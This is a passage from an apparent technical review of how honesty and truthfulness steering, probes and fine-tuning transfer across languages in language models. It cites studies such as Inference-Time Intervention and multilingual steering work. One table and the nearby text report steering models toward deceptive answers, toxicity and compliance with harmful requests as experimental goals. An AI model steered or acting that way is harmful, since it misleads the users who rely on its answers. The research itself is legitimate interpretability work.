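The value of 1.2 could have several causes. The feature could be weaker in the second language, or rotated by 53 degrees, since cos 53° is about 0.6. An offset could also lower the value by 0.8 on every input. An offset in the other direction would cause a different problem, pushing the model to say "I don't know" even to questions it can answer.

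It is also possible that 0.8 of the English value has nothing to do with knowledge and comes from the text being in English. Fine-tuning can easily pick this up. In a single training step on one example, the update to the matrix is

ΔW = −η g h_trainᵀ,

where η is the step size, h_train is the layer's input for that example, and g measures how the error depends on the layer's output. The vector v is therefore just h_train, and the effect on a new input is proportional to h_train · h. Everything the two inputs have in common contributes, including their language.

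Training on contrasting examples should reduce this problem. If the model learns to say "I don't know" to unanswerable English questions and to answer the others, the two kinds of example push the weights in opposite directions, and much of what they have in common cancels out. A mass-mean probe cancels shared features in the same way, by subtracting one average from another. Abstention should therefore transfer better when the training data include answerable questions, but no one seems to have tested this.

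A threshold can also exaggerate transfer. If the model in the example needed a push of only 1.0, it would say "I don't know" in both languages, and the training would seem to have transferred completely. Something like this may have happened with the Gemma models in Basque. Their gain in Basque was 91% of their gain in English when measured by their written answers, but only 38% when measured by the probability they gave to correct multiple-choice answers. The two tests differ in other ways, so the threshold may not be the only reason for the gap.

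## Can changing internal representations close the gaps between languages?

Steering internal representations can partly close the gaps between languages, at least for recalling facts. It has helped models give correct answers in their weaker languages, and vectors computed in one language have changed style and grammar in others. There is much less evidence on honesty, and there appears to be none on sycophancy. One large study steered models towards truthful answers and a chosen language at the same time, but its averages do not show how much truthfulness improved in each language.

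### How Inference-Time Intervention works

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early method for steering models towards truth. On TruthfulQA, probes on LLaMA-7B's internal states identified true answers more reliably than the model produced them, with a gap of about 40 percentage points. The method tries to close that gap by pushing the internal states in the direction that the probes associate with truth.

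The method first chooses which attention heads to change. Each layer contains several heads, and each head produces its own short list of numbers before the layer combines them. The researchers paired the TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers, which gave 5,918 examples, and trained a linear probe on every head. Many probes did no better than guessing, while the best, in layer 14, was 83.3% accurate on held-out examples. The method ranks the heads by their probes' accuracy and changes only the top K.

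The second step is to choose a direction, θ, for each selected head. It can be the probe's weights or the mass-mean direction. The third is to set the strength, α. The hidden state after the layer is then

x_next = x + Σ Q_h (a_h + α σ_h θ_h),

where a_h is the output of head h and the matrix Q_h converts it to the length of a hidden state. For heads outside the top K, θ_h is zero. The number σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ_h, so the same α pushes every selected head equally far relative to its normal range. The model repeats the push for each token it writes.

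In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger steering made the model less helpful, so Li and colleagues mainly used a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness. They chose K and α by trial and error. The method also improved results on three other benchmarks, but by less. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports further gains on TruthfulQA with a newer steering method, although it used only 81 questions to both compute and test its vectors.

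### Truthfulness steering outside English

The closest test in other languages is the study by Gurgurov and colleagues, who used nine models. For each behaviour, they computed a mass-mean direction d at every layer. The truthfulness direction came from true and false TruthfulQA answers in English. They compared a constant push, which adds the same multiple of d everywhere, with a gated push:

h′ = h + (g · h + b) d

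The gate, with weights g and constant b, uses the current hidden state h to set the strength. It can apply a strong push where the behaviour is weak and almost none where it is already strong. Training a gate required only 60 example answers and did not change the model or the direction.

The table shows the average scores over the nine models, which combine truthfulness (or its opposite) with relevance to the question:

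| Goal | Instruction in the prompt | Constant push | Gated push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | 76.9 | 77.7 | 80.2 |
| Deceptive answers | 73.0 | 65.0 | 87.7 |

For truthful answers, the gated push beat a plain instruction by only 3.3 points, and it beat the constant push in just five of the nine models. Gating made a much bigger difference when the goal was deception. These scores compare the three methods with one another, so they don't show how much any of them improved on a model with no instruction or steering.

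The researchers then steered two things at once, the behaviour and the output language. This table averages over seven behaviours, each steered in both directions:

| Method | All nine languages | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.7 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.4 | 73.3 | 69.2 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 | 71.2 | 57.7 |
| Constant pushes | 49.6 | 70.6 | 26.5 |

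Two constant pushes interfered badly with each other in Arabic, and training the gates together largely solved the problem. The jointly trained gates also worked in six languages not used to build them, including Hindi and Czech. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that behavioural directions from English can transfer across languages.

These averages are hard to interpret for honesty. Truthfulness is one of 14 goals, and the others include toxic answers and compliance with harmful requests, which post-trained models resist when a prompt asks for them. Prompting scored 15.4 and 8.4 on those two goals when the researchers tested each alone, so its lower average is weak evidence of how well it works for truthfulness. Steering the output language also differs from asking a question in that language, because the model may understand an English question better.

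Steering also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge tests. In two Llama models, accuracy fell from 70.7% without steering to 63.9% with the jointly trained gates and 41.6% with constant pushes. A method meant to make answers more truthful should preserve most of a model's knowledge. A better test would ask a model translated TruthfulQA questions in each language, with and without the English truth vector, and count both truthful and informative answers.

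### Steering a model towards facts it already has

The strongest evidence that steering can narrow a gap between languages comes from factual recall. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.2-3B to complete 2,862 facts in six languages. It completed only 21.3% of the prompts correctly. They used the logit lens to divide the errors into two kinds. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct answer appeared in English around layer 21, but the model failed to translate it into the prompt's language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never reached the top of the ranking.

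They made a separate vector for each kind of error. The model could translate 56.1% of the answers when asked directly, so it was not using all its translation ability when recalling facts. The first vector was therefore the average hidden state during translation minus the average during recall. Adding it at layer 21 raised the share of correct English answers that became correct final answers from 39.56% to 67.74%. It helped most in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

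The second vector addressed the earlier stage. Five worked examples in the prompt made the model much more likely to find the correct English answer, and Lu and colleagues extracted a vector that had a similar effect without the examples. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19.04 points on average and by up to 37.6 points in the weakest language. Neither vector was specific to a language or represented truth. They made answers more accurate by getting the model to use what it had learned.

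Other methods repair the same conversion step. In their study of factual recall, Wang and colleagues used correctly answered questions to fit a linear shortcut for each language that bypasses the error-prone final layers. von Rad and colleagues found that their reinforcement learning also helped with this step. Before training, the English form of the correct answer often ranked high while the target-language form ranked low. After training, the target-language form rose above the English one in the later layers.

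Another approach maps the whole hidden state towards English. In *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fitted a matrix W for each layer on 500 translated sentence pairs. They then added a multiple of the mapped state, αWh, to the hidden state h of the prompt's last token. This raised BLOOMZ-7B's average accuracy by 1.1 to 5.0 points on five language-understanding tasks. Translating the questions with Google Translate worked better than the intervention on three of the five.

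In this study, a map fitted on ordinary news and web text helped on unrelated tasks, whereas in the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, replacing hidden states with mapped ones made the models' verdicts worse. The difference may be that this method keeps the original state and adds a multiple of the mapped state to it. Besides translations, the method also needed labelled examples for each language and task to tune α.

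A model can also give different answers to a factual question in different languages without either being wrong. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) studied questions with several valid answers, such as the nationality of someone with two passports, and tried to make Gemma 3 12B, prompted in English, answer as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Steering brought the distribution of answers closer to the target language's in eight of nine comparisons, but only after a search over 48 layers and 15 strengths, and the best settings differed between languages. Asking the model to take the perspective of someone from the relevant country also worked in eight of nine comparisons and was the best method overall. Manev concludes that the inconsistency depends at least partly on which stored answer the model selects.

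### What steering has done for other traits

Experiments on style and opinion give a better idea of how a vector from one language behaves in another. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests mass-mean vectors computed from figurative and literal sentences. The researchers asked four models to continue plain image captions in six languages and counted metaphors, idioms, irony and sarcasm. Over 408 comparisons, a vector from another language raised the share of continuations with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%. There was a statistically significant increase in 233 comparisons and a significant decrease in six.

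They also split each language's vector into the average of the other languages' vectors and what remained of its own vector after removing that average direction. The average steered at least as well as the full vector, while the remainder steered less well. So most of the useful part was shared, even for expressions that vary widely between languages.

Vectors from one language can work well in other languages even when vectors from those languages work poorly in it. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors raised the rate in other languages by 18.9 points on average, but vectors from other languages lowered the rate in Bengali by 0.6 points. German showed the opposite pattern, with gains of 6.7 points as a source and 19.4 as a target. The model reached 20.8% in Bengali when the prompt asked for figurative language, so the poor result there wasn't simply due to inability. In Ministral, vectors from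 other languages raised the rate in Bengali by average amounts of 4.4 to 8.7 points.

A vector's length matters as well as its direction. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) computed sentiment vectors from lists of positive and negative words and tested them in 11 languages. Vectors from the pooled word lists of all the languages worked better than English vectors for most of the mid- and low-resource languages. The researchers found that large English vectors could overwhelm the more compact representations of low-resource languages and make the output incoherent, which they call linguistic collapse.

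Inference-Time Intervention could have the same problem if σ were measured only in English. Suppose the hidden states have a standard deviation of 2 along the truth direction in English but 0.5 in Hausa. A push of 10 is then five standard deviations in English and 20 in Hausa. Measuring σ in each language would avoid this and would require no truth labels once the direction is fixed. The sentiment result may be partly due to vector length, because averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. Giving the English and pooled vectors the same length would show how much the change of direction contributed.

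In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) steered the political opinions of two 7-billion-parameter models towards neutrality. They mapped each language's hidden states onto the English ones with a transformation that preserves distances, then applied one shared steering vector. They report that this reduced political bias in both models, more in DeepSeek than in Mistral, with little loss of quality.

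The method steers the model most strongly when its next-token prediction is most certain. That makes sense for toning down strong opinions but may suit honesty less well, because "I don't know" is often the right answer when the model's predictions are uncertain.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports that the direction for refusing harmful requests transfers well from languages in which the model refuses reliably and poorly from others. If honesty directions transfer similarly, the best source language would be one in which the model already responds honestly.

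Steering can also change the output language by accident. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that pushing a model towards English worked over a wider range of settings than pushing it away, and that very strong pushes in late layers led to repetition or a change of meaning. A truth vector computed from English text may also partly represent the English language, so researchers need to check the output language after steering, as they do after fine-tuning.

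### Why reading a signal does not guarantee changing it

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, tested whether a probe that works in a new language also provides a steering vector that works there. The experiments used one multilingual model, XGLM-1.7B, and sentences with correct and incorrect subject–verb agreement in 17 languages. For each language, Rahbar trained a probe at the model's middle layer, applied it to the other 16 languages, and then added the probe's direction to the hidden states while the model read sentences in those languages.

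Probes transferred less well between languages whose grammars differed more (r = −0.66). But probes trained on Hindi, Urdu, Turkish or Arabic did no better than chance even when tested in the same language. Leaving out these four languages weakened the correlation to −0.47, perhaps partly because they were among the most distant.

Rahbar measured steering by how strongly the model preferred the grammatical sentence, as a difference in log-probability. Compared with a random direction of the same size, a language's own direction increased this preference by 6.21 on average, which multiplies the odds in favour of the grammatical sentence by about 500. Another language's direction increased it by 2.85, or a factor of about 17. Unlike probe transfer, the steering effect did not clearly decline with distance (p = 0.155). The 272 language pairs come from only 17 languages, so they are not independent.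 Treating them as independent would have made the decline appear highly significant.

Directions from all 17 languages, including the four whose probes had failed, beat random ones on average when used to steer the other languages. Selecting directions by probe accuracy would have discarded some that worked. Seventeen languages are too few to rule out a modest effect of distance between languages, and a result on agreement in one small model may not hold for truth.

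A direction can also detect lies without being useful for steering. In *Rift*, a direction that detected lies in five languages failed to steer the model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, steering with the direction that best detected falsehood across domains slightly lowered the probability of correct answers. If later layers don't use the difference a probe detects, steering along it changes the probe's score but not the answer.

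Even a direction that later layers do use has to be converted differently for the two purposes. Suppose that a matrix W turns a hidden state x in a second language into its English counterpart, xW, as in linear projection. An English probe with weights w then gives the score

(xW) · w = x · (Ww),

so the equivalent probe in the second language has the weights Ww. For steering, we need a change d in the second language that amounts to adding v in English:

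(x + d)W = xW + v, so dW = v and d = vW⁺.

The probe is multiplied by W, but the steering vector is multiplied by W⁺, the pseudo-inverse of W. The two operations turn a vector the same way if W is a pure rotation, but they give different directions if W also stretches some dimensions.

For example, suppose W leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 4, and w and v are both (1, 1). The converted probe is then (1, 4) and the converted steering vector is (1, 0.25), which are 62 degrees apart. Adding the steering vector has the same effect as adding (1, 1) in English, as intended, and raises the probe's score by 2. Adding the probe's weights instead has the same effect as adding (1, 16) in English. This raises the score by 17, but nearly all of the movement is in the second coordinate, so a large rise in the score doesn't prove that steering had the intended effect.

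Errors in W also matter more for steering. If W shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its size, W⁺ enlarges it a hundredfold, along with any error in the estimate. If W removes a direction completely, no change in the second language can reproduce that part of v. The distance-preserving maps of Nadeem and colleagues avoid both problems, but they can't correct for stretching.

When there are fewer translated pairs than dimensions, the formula for d has a simpler meaning. Earlier, W was fitted as X_other⁺ X_English, and its pseudo-inverse is then X_English⁺ X_other, provided that no hidden state in either set is a weighted sum of the others. A mass-mean vector is itself a weighted sum of hidden states, v = cX_English, with positive weights in c for true statements and negative weights for false ones. If the map and the vector come from the same sentences,

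vW⁺ = c X_English X_English⁺ X_other = c X_other.

This is the mass-mean vector of the translations, so mapping the English vector is the same as computing a new vector in the second language with the English labels. As with projected probes, the mapped vector's success would show that the English vector transfers only if the map came from other text.

A constant offset between languages cancels out of a mass-mean vector, so mean shifting doesn't change the vector. Mean shifting inside a running model steers the model towards English in general, and could make it answer in English.

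### Training models to align their middle layers

Instead of correcting hidden states each time the model runs, developers can train it to represent translations alike. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, alternated ordinary fine-tuning steps with alignment steps in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each alignment step minimized

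L = −log [exp(sim(h_s, h_t)) / Σ exp(sim(h_s, h_v))],

where h_s is a sentence's average hidden state in the middle layer, h_t is that of its translation, and the sum runs over the sentences in the batch. The loss falls when a sentence is more similar to its own translation than to other sentences.

One task was to label the parts of a spoken command, such as its time and place. The researchers trained the models on this task in five high-resource languages and tested them on 15 others. Alignment raised the average F1 score in those 15 from 60.2 to 61.7 in Llama and from 53.5 to 55.3 in Qwen. Most of the gain was in the five test languages that were also used for alignment, where scores rose from 51.7 to 55.5 in Llama and from 41.6 to 46.5 in Qwen. The other ten gained about 0.4 points on average, and test languages in non-Latin scripts gained about 0.5.

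Better alignment may not have caused these gains. Liu and Niehues measured alignment by how often they could find a sentence's translation from its hidden state, averaged over languages and layers. In Llama, this rose from 39.4% to 73.2%. In Qwen, it fell from 20.9% to 20.5%, yet Qwen improved slightly more than Llama on the task. Because the average covers all language pairs, it might not reflect an improvement in the few that the training targeted.

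Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, question whether aligning a model's representations across languages improves transfer. They aligned XLM-R, which doesn't generate text, on four language pairs. They then trained it in English to classify sentences by topic or words by part of speech, and tested it in nine other languages. Measures of alignment did not reliably predict whether accuracy would rise or fall. The weight changes that improved alignment were often nearly at right angles to those that improved accuracy on the task, so improving one did little to improve the other.

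However, the result depended on how much of the model they trained on the task. When they trained the whole model, alignment changed average accuracy on sentences by −4 to +1 points. When they froze the model and trained only a linear classifier on top, every version that included sentence-level alignment gained 10 to 15 points. Word-level alignment alone lowered accuracy by 6 to 20 points.

A linear classifier on a frozen model is essentially a probe, so alignment training might improve honesty detectors more than it improves honesty fine-tuning, as long as it aligns whole statements instead of single words. No one seems to have tested either effect in a model that writes text. The nearest result is from Liu and colleagues, whose truthfulness training brought languages closer together but hardly improved the model's ability to pick the best answer from a list.

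### Which remedy fits which cause

The earlier list of causes helps to match remedies to gaps. Most of the evidence in this table comes from traits other than honesty:

| Cause of the gap | Remedy that could help | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The shared feature is only weakly active | A stronger or gated push | The recall vector of Lu and colleagues |
| The hidden states are offset | Mean shifting, for a probe's threshold | False-premise probes in early layers |
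| The hidden states are rotated or stretched | A linear map, or a vector computed in the target language | Maps towards English in BLOOMZ |
| The final layers do not express the signal | A conversion vector, a shortcut past the final layers, or training for consistency | Conversion of correct English answers, from 40% to 68% |
| The behaviour depends on the training language | Training or vectors from several languages | Pooled sentiment vectors |
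| The model lacks the knowledge | None of these | |

The wrong remedy can make a model's answers worse. If the final layers fail to convert a correct answer into the target language, strengthening a truth vector in the middle layers will help little and may disrupt the rest of the text. If the feature is weak, a stronger vector is reasonable, but its strength has to be set using the target language. A fixed strength may improve honesty unevenly across languages, and it could make answers unreadable in a language where it is too high.

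Poor access to knowledge is easily mistaken for missing knowledge. In most of the errors that Lu and colleagues examined, no correct answer was visible in the hidden states, yet their second vector still corrected some of these errors. A better test than inspecting the hidden states is to ask the same question in English and other languages the model handles well, with a few worked examples in the prompt. If the model fails every time, it probably never learned the fact.

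In that case, no vector, map or alignment step can supply the answer. Steering towards truth could even make the model state a guess more confidently. As with honesty training, the best possible result is that the model says it doesn't know, which requires a working signal for where its knowledge in that language ends. To answer correctly, the model would need more training text or documents it can consult.
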